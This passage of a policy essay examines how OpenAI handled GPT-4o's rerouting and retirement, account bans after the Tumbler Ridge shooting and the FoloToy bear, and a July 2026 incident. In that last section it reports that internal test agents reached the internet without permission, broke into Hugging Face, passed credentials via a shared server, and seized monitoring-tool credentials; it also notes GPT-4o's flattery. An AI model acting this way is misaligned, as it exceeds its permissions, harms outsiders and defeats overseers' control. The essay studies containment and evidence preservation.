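An outside study complicates both sides' accounts. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) scripted 14 conversations, on subjects from burnout to self-harm, and ran each five times on each of three OpenAI models. An automated tool scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

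| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o was worse at recognizing a crisis and better at avoiding risky advice. When a fictional 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored two points lower than GPT-4o on the safety of its advice.

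If these scores are right, rerouting a suicidal teenager's message is a clear gain, but rerouting every emotional message may replace one risk with another. But Keeman and Keeman didn't test the system that received the rerouted messages. One of them founded the company that makes the scoring tool, and nobody had yet checked its scores against human experts' scores. The equal empathy scores also don't prove that users imagined the difference, because people may have been missing GPT-4o's humour or habits of phrasing, which the tool didn't score.

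OpenAI could test the rerouting with records it already has, without leaving any user unprotected. It could take a sample of flagged messages, generate answers from both the model the user chose and the substitute, and have clinicians compare them without knowing which was which. A sample of unflagged messages would show how many emergencies the detector misses.

OpenAI has also developed a method that might make some switches unnecessary. It describes short, temporary "safety summaries" of worrying things a user said earlier, which ChatGPT can consider in a later conversation that would otherwise look harmless. Giving the user's chosen model this context would be a smaller change than switching to another model. But users lose some privacy, because the summaries record some of their worst moments.

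### The retirement

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer versions of GPT-5 offered the warmth and creative help that GPT-4o's users had asked for, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. It gave no safety reason, although seven more lawsuits had alleged the previous November that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations.

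A petition disputed the 0.1% figure. Free users could not select GPT-4o, and paying users had to switch back to it manually because ChatGPT kept moving them to GPT-5. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people would have used the model if OpenAI had offered it to everyone. It may also represent about half a million people, since OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users the previous April, though daily and weekly figures are not strictly comparable.

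Fifteen days is hard to describe as "plenty of notice". Business and education customers had about nine weeks, since they could keep GPT-4o until 3 April inside their Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT they had set up for particular tasks), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI could reply that everyone had known since August that the model's return might be temporary. It has since allowed more time, announcing in May 2026 that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT in 30 days and the reasoning model o3 in 90.

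On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. By October, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o.

Wu's study of the campaign covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or answer for them, and in 42% they wanted GPT-4o restored or kept. About 21% of these posts included objections to rerouting and other changes to how the model behaved, 12% included requests for fairer transitions, such as longer notice, and only 1% included requests for compensation or similar redress. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts and has not finished checking how reliably it classified the demands. The figures suggest that the campaign was about more than getting GPT-4o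 back, but they describe the campaign's posts, not the opinions of ChatGPT users in general.

### What an adult user can claim

The most ambitious claim is a right to keep a model unchanged. It has some merit, because people spend months learning how a model responds and arranging their work around it, and OpenAI already sells software developers dated versions that stay fixed while they are on offer. But a fixed model keeps its faults. The flattering version of April 2025 was also GPT-4o, and some users liked it. If each had been entitled to keep it, OpenAI could not have completed the rollback. It is also unclear which GPT-4o people would be entitled to, since OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the first year.

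At the other extreme, a user who dislikes a change can cancel the subscription, as with any disappointing product. Nobody can expect a company to run an unpopular product forever. But cancelling is a weaker remedy when users cannot take what they value with them. Lai found few posts about moving to another service and links this to users' belief that their companion existed only in that model. One user wrote, "Without the 40, he's not Rui." A company might reasonably decline to encourage such a belief. Users also cannot decide to leave over a change they do not know about.

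Users' claim to notice is therefore the best supported. Giving notice takes little effort, leaves the developer free to act, and lets people prepare. When a developer retires a model to save effort, as OpenAI did here, users can also fairly expect a period when both the old and new models are available. Ninety days seems a better length than fifteen for a model that OpenAI knew some people relied on emotionally.

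The case for acting without notice is much stronger when someone may be in immediate danger. A person who tells GPT-4o that they want to die may have chosen that model because it tends to agree with them. Asking permission to switch them to a more careful model would take time and leave the decision to someone who may be in no state to make it. Telling them that software has classed them as a suicide risk could humiliate them, or teach them to reword the message to get the old model back. In the flattery episode, too, advance notice would have left hundreds of millions of people with a harmful version for longer.

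This justifies switching first, but not leaving the reply unlabelled. Turley compared the safety switch with the one ChatGPT makes when a question needs more thought, so naming the model behind each reply wouldn't reveal the user's state of mind. OpenAI was already willing to name the model to anyone who asked, so the protection didn't depend on secrecy. A user who learns of the switch by accident may stop confiding in ChatGPT, or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

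The argument also weakens as OpenAI reroutes more kinds of conversation. When an adult is sad but in no danger, OpenAI could switch models, label the reply and offer the user's chosen model again. Its announcements about the routing describe no way to decline a switch or report a mistaken one. Teenagers need firmer treatment, and in September 2025 OpenAI had limited ways to tell them from adults. By January 2026 it was predicting users' ages in most markets and said it followed the principle of "treating adults like adults". Age prediction makes mistakes, but it weakens the case for giving every adult the safeguards designed for a child.

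### Testing a model after it has gone

The lawsuits over GPT-4o depend on how it behaved in particular conversations, some of them long. A transcript shows what it wrote. To learn whether it would have written the same thing to anyone, or whether a safer setting would have prevented it, investigators need to run it again. They would need OpenAI to have saved:

- the model weights of the exact version, since GPT-4o changed several times under one name
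- the system prompt in force at that hour, which OpenAI rewrote on the Sunday night of the flattery episode while the faulty weights were still running
- whatever ChatGPT had stored about the user and added to the conversation
- the filters and settings around the model, and software that can still run it
- a record of which model wrote each reply, because after September 2025 some replies in a GPT-4o conversation came from another
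- the test results and testers' comments from before the release, which show what the company knew

A single rerun of a conversation would be weak evidence, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. In Keeman and Keeman's self-harm scenario, GPT-4o failed to recognize the crisis early on in two of five runs, so an expert who ran it once could have reported a serious failure or none. Investigators should repeat a conversation many times and report how often the harmful reply appears.

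Outsiders already cannot do this for the version that mattered most to users. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to release a fixed, dated copy of the GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT, but Wu found that it never did. The latest such copy dates from November 2024. Software developers could also use chatgpt-4o-latest, which was updated to follow the ChatGPT version, until OpenAI removed it on 17 February 2026. Keeman and Keeman used GPT-4o through the API, so they may have tested a different version from the one people mourned.

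OpenAI is also withdrawing the remaining versions. It planned to withdraw the original May 2024 version on 23 October 2026, and *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that a shutdown of older models went ahead that day. GPT-4o is due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). After that, independent researchers will need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order to test it.

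*Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) reports that companies almost never delete a retired model completely. But OpenAI does not appear to have promised to keep GPT-4o. According to 量子位, Anthropic committed in November 2025 to keep, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it has released publicly or used heavily internally. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their answers, and it left Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026.

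This promise is a better basis for later testing than no promise, but it covers only the weights, the first item on the list. Without the instructions and routing records, nobody can use the weights to reproduce what a particular user saw. The promise would also lapse if Anthropic went out of business, and it gives injured people and independent experts no right to use what the company has kept. The opposite problem arises when a model is under investigation and the developer has to block its own staff from accessing it.

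Some of GPT-4o's supporters want OpenAI to publish the model's weights. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the March 2025 version, arguing that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous action. Those ratings do not cover the harm alleged in the lawsuits, and OpenAI could not reroute a suicidal user's message on a copy it did not control. The coalition's fallback request, a public promise not to delete GPT-4o, is easier to support. OpenAI could go further and deposit a complete snapshot with an independent archive, so that courts and approved researchers could test the model without its returning to general use. As of October, OpenAI had not answered the campaign.

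## Account bans: the Tumbler Ridge attacker and the FoloToy bear

A ban applies to one account, unlike OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o, which affected everyone who used the model. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia over conversations about violence but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, that user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. In November 2025, OpenAI cut off the Singapore toymaker FoloToy after testers found that its talking teddy bear, which used OpenAI's model, gave answers unsafe for children. OpenAI had good reason for both bans, but neither removed the danger. The ChatGPT user opened a second account, and the bear was soon on sale again with another company's chatbot.

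### From a flag to the police

People send ChatGPT far more messages than any staff could read, so OpenAI first uses software to look for signs of prohibited use. If the signs are strong enough, the software flags the account and a human reviewer reads the conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI said a small team handled cases in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban the account, and it might refer the case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer users who talked only about harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

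The reviewer must decide whether the user broke the rules and whether to tell the police. It is reasonable to require more evidence before telling the police, because a mistaken report may send officers to someone's home and OpenAI cannot take it back, while a user banned by mistake loses a service and can appeal to OpenAI's support team. But if the two thresholds are far apart, OpenAI will ban some people it considers too dangerous to serve without reporting them to anyone.

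A warning may be enough for someone who was only testing the limits, but a person with a real plan learns from it that the company is watching. A ban also alerts that person, and the company can no longer see what they do next.

Appeals can correct a wrongful ban, but they don't help when a reviewer wrongly decides that a user is harmless, because the people in danger don't know about the decision and so cannot challenge it.

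Banned users can try to come back with a new email address. To catch them, a company can compare phone numbers, payment cards, devices and internet addresses with those of banned accounts. Strict matching misses people who change these details, while loose matching locks out relatives who share a computer.

### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities", considered a referral, and decided that the case did not meet its threshold, according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*.

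OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 26 February 2026, two days after Canadian ministers had questioned the company. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered both a ban and a referral. They banned the account, but OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what they could see at the time.

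The people suing OpenAI describe the review differently. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). No court has tested this claim. It is compatible with O'Leary's letter, since a company can reach a conclusion that some of its reviewers opposed. If the claim is true, the reviewers recognized the danger and someone else at OpenAI overruled them, which is harder to excuse than failing to notice the danger.

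OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. It then found the attacker's second account and passed it to the police. O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI already had a system for detecting people who return after a ban for violence, but discovered this account only once the attacker's name was public. The letter does not say how the attacker got past the system or when the second account was opened.

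The ban therefore did little to protect anyone. The attacker continued to use ChatGPT, apparently without OpenAI's knowledge. A ban is a reasonable way to stop someone from misusing a chatbot, but the danger here was mainly outside the chatbot, where OpenAI could only alert someone who could act.

### The new rule for referrals

O'Leary's letter sets out a looser rule. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral, because someone may be close to violence without describing a plan to a chatbot. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks of the thresholds its software uses. O'Leary wrote that, under the new rule, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

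OpenAI had begun this revision before the attack. In its letter, written 16 days after the shooting, it dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", but it did not mention going back over accounts it had banned under the old rule. A company that loosens its threshold has a short list of people it once considered reporting, and it could review that list much faster than it could scan new conversations. Such a review might have brought the attacker's account to the new experts before February, although the timing is uncertain.

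In the spring, Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

### How many innocent people would OpenAI report?

A rule requiring the company to report the attacker to the police would also apply to every user whose conversations look similar, and almost none of them will attack anyone. This makes the decision to call the police less obvious beforehand than it seems after an attack. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the conflict between public safety and protection from surveillance by companies and governments.

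Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users in a year and that 500 of them are planning a serious attack. Its software flags 90% of these people and one in a thousand of the others. Although fairly accurate, the software flags about 500,000 innocent people along with 450 real threats. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Under a strict rule, they refer 80% of the real threats and 1% of the innocent people, while under a looser rule they refer 90% and 5%. These figures are illustrative because OpenAI has not published the real ones.

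| Who goes to the police | Real threats referred | Real threats missed | Innocent people referred | Innocent people per real threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone flagged | 450 | 50 | 500,000 | 1,111 |
| Those referred under the looser rule | 405 | 95 | 25,000 | 62 |
| Those referred under the strict rule | 360 | 140 | 5,000 | 14 |

Human review matters a great deal because without it, the police would receive more than a thousand useless reports for every useful one and would probably stop reading them. Choosing between the two review rules is harder because the looser rule finds 45 more real threats but also reports 20,000 more innocent people, or about 444 for each extra threat. If real attackers are a tenth as common as the example assumes, that ratio rises to about 4,440.

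Whether that is too many depends on what happens to the people reported. If a trained officer reads the conversation, checks police records and usually takes no further action, even 444 false reports may be acceptable for a chance to prevent several deaths. If armed officers go to each address, some of those visits will end badly, especially for people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's promised police contacts could matter as much as its new threshold, because they can send an uncertain report to someone equipped to assess it. The police may also know things OpenAI doesn't, such as whether the person has access to guns.

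The harm from false reports is less visible. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts that frighten them, and some will stop doing so if they expect the company to call the police. OpenAI also has users in countries where the police are a threat to people who criticize the government, so a rule designed for Canada could do harm elsewhere.

These numbers are a good argument against reporting everyone whom the software flags. They are a much weaker defence of the decision in June 2025 if two reviewers had recommended a referral, because the reviewers would already have singled the account out from the half million. The relevant figure is how often reviewers are right when they recommend calling the police. OpenAI may not know this, since it cannot see what most people do after it bans them. It could at least publish how many referrals its reviewers recommend each year, how many it makes,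 and how many the police find useful. O'Leary's letter commits the company to "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" but doesn't list any figures.

### The lawsuits

By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in a California federal court over the shooting, from victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the local school district. Thirty of them were filed after mediation collapsed. Eby said that OpenAI had walked away from the talks, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

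In September, OpenAI argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. In filings quoted by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company cited questions about the province's policing, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools, as well as the witnesses and records there. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules could allow some families to recover little more than funeral costs.

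On 18 November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the cases, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California ruling that psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI answers that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but a company that employs people to look for violent users may still have a duty to those in danger. On the other hand, a therapist usually knows the patient, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had only text from a stranger.

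OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, as it does books and video games. This argument applies better to the complaints about what ChatGPT wrote than to the complaint that OpenAI's staff kept quiet about a flagged account.

Even if OpenAI had a duty, the plaintiffs must connect its silence to the deaths. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but the call would have come eight months before the attack, and nobody knows how the police would have responded. In the California psychotherapy case, the therapist did alert the campus police, but they questioned the patient and let him go before he murdered a student, Tatiana Tarasoff.

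### Who may read the conversations

Unlike the crash file in Key Largo, which nearly disappeared, the attacker's thousands of messages survived. The dispute is over who may read them. OpenAI gave the second account to the police. Niki Sharma, the attorney general at the time, told reporters in September that the company had refused to share the chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI also asked the court to keep the conversations sealed.

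On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected that request and ordered their release on 8 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives her reasons. OpenAI had cited the continuing RCMP investigation, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Two articles about the conversations in the magazine *Mother Jones* had also made much of the material public that autumn. The judge let the parties redact passages with practical guidance on weapons and explosives, as the plaintiffs had asked.

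The judge refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. The attacker had told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health, and the judge considered the chatbot's replies to such a person a central issue in the cases.

OpenAI had also relied on British Columbia's privacy law. Judge Corley noted that in more than a month nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest. This is good evidence that the government did not object, but weaker evidence that private individuals had no objection. A classmate or relative whom the attacker mentioned may not know that their name is in the logs. Before such a release, someone should check for these people and remove details irrelevant to the case.

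The ruling could make it easier for other families to get logs. The US Stored Communications Act limits when companies can disclose the contents of users' electronic communications, and email and social media companies have long used it to resist demands in civil lawsuits. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act would fit ChatGPT poorly, because an email provider carries messages between other people, whereas OpenAI runs the system that answers the user's messages. But her finding doesn't bind other judges, and Congress has not decided what should happen to chatbot conversations after the user dies.

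The parents of a dead user may want to know what the chatbot told their child, and they may be able to open the account on the child's phone. People harmed by a user have no such access. After a man in Connecticut killed his mother and himself in August 2025, her estate sued OpenAI and complained that the company had declined to provide his full chat history. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, by contrast, OpenAI gave the court chat transcripts under seal, arguing that the family's excerpts lacked context.

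A company that may be at fault should not decide which conversations its opponents can see. But handing every log to any relative who asks would be unfair to the dead, who may have told a chatbot things they kept from their family. A court can order the company to preserve everything, let both sides' lawyers and experts read what is relevant, and decide separately what the public needs to know. Families shouldn't have to sue to get OpenAI to preserve the records. They could ask for that soon after a death and argue about access later.

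### The order to keep deleted chats

If OpenAI kept every conversation forever, it would never lose evidence of this kind. A court came close to requiring this in 2025, when *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. The publishers feared that users who had asked ChatGPT for paywalled articles would destroy evidence by deleting those conversations. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete.

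OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it. The order required it to keep those chats for the next four and a half months, along with temporary chats that users had expected to disappear. It covered free users, ordinary subscribers and many software developers, but not enterprise and education customers or developers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. The loss of privacy therefore fell mainly on people with less power to negotiate. At least one user asked to intervene in the case, but the judge refused.

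OpenAI said that it kept the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could open it. This limited the harm, but people who had deleted a conversation about an illness or an affair no longer controlled it, and a large archive of such conversations is attractive to hackers and to lawyers in other disputes. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved.

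The publishers had a legitimate interest in the evidence, but the order preserved a vast number of people's private conversations to find those relevant to a dispute about news articles. A random sample with names removed might have shown how often ChatGPT reproduced articles while intruding much less on users' privacy.

The order happened to be in force when OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account, so it probably saved any conversations the attacker deleted that month. But OpenAI had already identified the account and could have preserved that one alone, so this case doesn't justify storing everyone's deleted chats.

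A narrower rule would protect most of the evidence. When a company bans someone for violence, it could lock a copy of the conversations, the reviewers' notes and their reasons for not calling the police, then delete these records after a fixed period unless an investigation has begun. Thirty days would have been too short in this case, because eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. In 2025, Anthropic's published practice was to keep conversations for up to two years if they broke its rules. Any rule tied to bans or violations would still miss people whom the software never flagged. In those cases, investigators would depend on whatever the user had not deleted, and on someone, such as a prosecutor, sending a preservation notice soon after the incident becomes known.

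### Cutting off a teddy bear

FoloToy's Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that answered children aloud, was one of four AI toys that consumer advocates tested for U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Trouble in Toyland* (2025). When it ran on GPT-4o, its default model, the bear discussed sexual practices in detail and asked the user about their own preferences. With a model from the French developer Mistral, which owners could also select, it explained where to find knives and pills and how to light matches. Landymore distinguishes between the two models' responses in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, while other reports blurred them.

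A day after the report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules on protecting minors, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension. FoloToy first planned to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit, Futurism reports.

Stopping sales did not affect the bears that families already had. Those bears relied on FoloToy's online service, which sent a child's words to a language model and returned the answer. If OpenAI's model had been the only one available, the suspension would have stopped them from talking. But FoloToy could connect them to a different model, and Mistral's had also failed the test, so the suspension ended OpenAI's part in the danger without making the toy safe. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy appears to have told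 the public whether the bears stopped talking or switched models, or whether anyone warned parents.

The bear was off sale only briefly, if at all. According to AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, Kumma was available on FoloToy's website one Thursday at the same price and was listed as using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Before the end of November, FoloToy announced that it was resuming sales after "a full week" of review and testing.

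By then, FoloToy's customer website also offered two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1. Landymore took this as a sign that OpenAI had restored access, though neither company would confirm it. In March 2026, OpenAI told the PIRG researchers that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy continued to advertise GPT-5.1. In *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore considers whether FoloToy may have been advertising a model it did not use, opened another account under a different name, or mislabeled one of OpenAI's openly published models as GPT-5.1. Despite the earlier headline, the evidence does not show that OpenAI ever lifted the ban.

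OpenAI could clear up part of this by disclosing when it suspends a maker of children's products and whether the suspension is still in force. Ordinary users deserve privacy about their bans, but a company that sells toys to the public has a much weaker claim to privacy, and parents need the information.

When PIRG retested the bear in December 2025, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual practices. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* says that the company tightened the rules on topics and installed new safeguards through its cloud service, which users cannot change. This remote repair by the deployer could reach bears already sold as well as new ones. The ban may have prompted the repair, but so may the bad publicity and the approach of Christmas. The retest also cannot show which change helped, since FoloToy had replaced both the safeguards and the model.

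Businesses seem able to return easily after a ban. PIRG's researchers tried to sign up as developers with several AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what they intended to build and whether it was for minors. On three of the platforms, the researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

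OpenAI bars children under 13 from using ChatGPT but lets toymakers use its models in products for them, and it has said that toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe. If OpenAI asked developers at sign-up whether their product was for children, some would lie, but the honest answers would give it a list of toys to test before they went on sale and of companies to contact when a model turned out to be unsafe for children.

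## The Hugging Face intrusion: stopping models while keeping the evidence

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. This time OpenAI had to stop its own models rather than ban a user. It also had to find out what the models had done and keep the records that Hugging Face, investigators and perhaps a court would need, and some of those records were on machines it could no longer trust.

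The main model involved was an internal prototype that only a few OpenAI researchers used. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the prototype a "pre-release model", but a week later the company said it had never intended to release the model. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public, although the copies under test ran with reduced safeguards.

This limits what we can learn from the case about systems in public use. OpenAI owned the prototype, the tests and the machines, so it could shut them down without anyone's permission. Its products stayed available to customers. The people affected were outsiders who had never agreed to the test. Regulators may also have less power over such a model, since Europe's reporting rules may not cover it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. But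 the case is useful for studying how developers keep evidence, because OpenAI published a dated account of what it did.

### Earlier chances to stop

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes several warnings before the intrusion. The models were running as agents, copies that carry out long tasks with software tools. In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Staff on call traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

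Stopping the internal test would have lost OpenAI some computing time and delayed the result, and nobody outside the company depended on the run. A developer can therefore justify pausing an internal test on much weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a public model.

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out Artifactory, the internal server that supplied them with software packages. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July it brought a rebuilt server online with the known flaw blocked, and on 7 July it restarted its cyber tests. Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July.

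OpenAI had repaired a flaw in the server without dealing with the agents' behaviour. The agents had been using the server as a message board to pass each other methods and credentials. The managers responsible for incident response did not know how significant this behaviour was. Waymo made a similar mistake in the spring when it let its cars back onto freeways after an incomplete fix.

It was right to save the storage before rebuilding, but it is unclear how much survived. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI attested that the switch to the new server erased every message on the earlier board. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI kept the old storage and the new server started empty. OpenAI's report quotes a message from 12 May, so the company has some record of the earlier board, but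 it does not say whether that record came from the saved storage or from transcripts of the agents' work. The outside reviewers saw only one transcript from before the switch.

### From the alert to the lockdown

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 16 July, it publicly disclosed the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

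OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems at that point. They then obtained more credentials, including some for the monitoring tool, before responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

| Date in July | What OpenAI did | Effect on the danger | Effect on the evidence |
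| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Took the server offline and saved its storage | Stopped the activity briefly | Preserved it |
| 6 | Switched to a rebuilt, empty server | Closed one route, but agents found another | Cleared the messages from the server in use |
| 19–20 | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones | Stopped the activity inside OpenAI | Low risk, though an agent's working memory can disappear when it stops |
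| 19–20 | Preserved, then removed, files that agents had left in a public account on another company's service | Kept others from using them | Preserved it |
| 20 | Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages | Cut off communication | Low risk, since disabling is not deleting |
| 20 | Removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six software containers that agents had created | Closed ways back in | Could have destroyed traces |
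| From about 20 | Wiped compromised machines and began rebuilding a cluster, a database and storage systems | Removed hidden ways back in | Could have destroyed a great deal |
| By 23 | Shut down the prototype's model family and locked its weights | Prevented further use | Preserved the weights but blocked tests on them |
| 25 | Stopped training and running the prototype and models derived from it | Closed any remaining gap | Kept the prototype from changing |
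| 29 | Found and shut down another saved version | Closed a gap that OpenAI had missed | Added a version for investigators to examine |

Preserved evidence can help a company contain an incident as well as explain it afterwards. Within hours, responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files preserved from the public account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of the credentials while responding to its own intrusion, which is how OpenAI discovered that its models were probably behind the attack. Willison (2026) highlights this detail from OpenAI's later talk at a security conference. If responders had deleted the files to prevent misuse, they might have taken much longer to make the connection.

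OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day. It later notified the owners of other services its models had used.

### What the wiped machines may have held

OpenAI "reimaged" the compromised machines, which means it wiped them and installed a clean system. This is a sensible precaution, because an intruder with full control of a machine can hide a way back in. But reimaging may also erase files, commands and local logs that exist nowhere else, and restarting a machine clears its working memory.

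A company can usually avoid this loss by disconnecting the machine to stop the harm, then copying its disk before wiping it. With more time, it can also copy the working memory. OpenAI does not say whether it made such copies of the wiped machines, or of the cluster and database it rebuilt. It may have, since the security company CrowdStrike was advising it from the early days of the response. The published timeline is precise to the minute, so many logs clearly survived, but logs stored elsewhere do not record everything on a disk.

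According to the timeline, containers and storage volumes that agents had created in OpenAI's cloud were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests. OpenAI does not say whether its staff or the agents deleted them. If the agents did, evidence was being lost while the company was still deciding what to do, which is a good reason to disconnect machines at the first sign of serious trouble.

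OpenAI could answer most of these questions by publishing a list of what it copied before each deletion or rebuild, with times and checksums. The list need not include the copied data itself, so it would reveal little to an attacker.

OpenAI's new incident plans are mostly about speed. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. A new protocol will set out who can decide to stop a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The published list of decisions does not include copying a machine before wiping it, and the 30-minute deadline makes it more important to settle that in advance.

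### Locking the model

OpenAI kept the prototype instead of deleting it. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their old locations and began changing the encryption keys. The company had to keep this model even though it did not want anyone to use it. With GPT-4o, by contrast, people feared that OpenAI would not keep the model after retiring it.

OpenAI reported that it had shut down all use of the model family by 23 July, but it did not stop training and running the prototype until 25 July, and it does not explain what was still happening in between. On 29 July it found a version it had missed because few people were using it. A developer needs a complete inventory of a model's copies before it can be sure it has stopped the model.

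It is also unclear whether the lockdown covered every model that investigators might need. On 19 July, a different internal model used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to Artifactory. This model is from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next public model. OpenAI describes it separately and does not say what happened to its weights.

Locking the prototype protected people, but it also prevented the outside reviewers from querying it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query it either. As with GPT-4o, transcripts alone cannot show how the agents would have behaved in other circumstances or under different instructions.

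OpenAI reports that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. That is encouraging for the public products, but it does not replace an independent test of the prototype. OpenAI could allow such a test by running a copy of the prototype on computers with no physical connection to any network, while keeping the original untouched. The separation would have to be physical because the environment that failed in July was also supposed to be isolated.

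### The outside review

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to a review by two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

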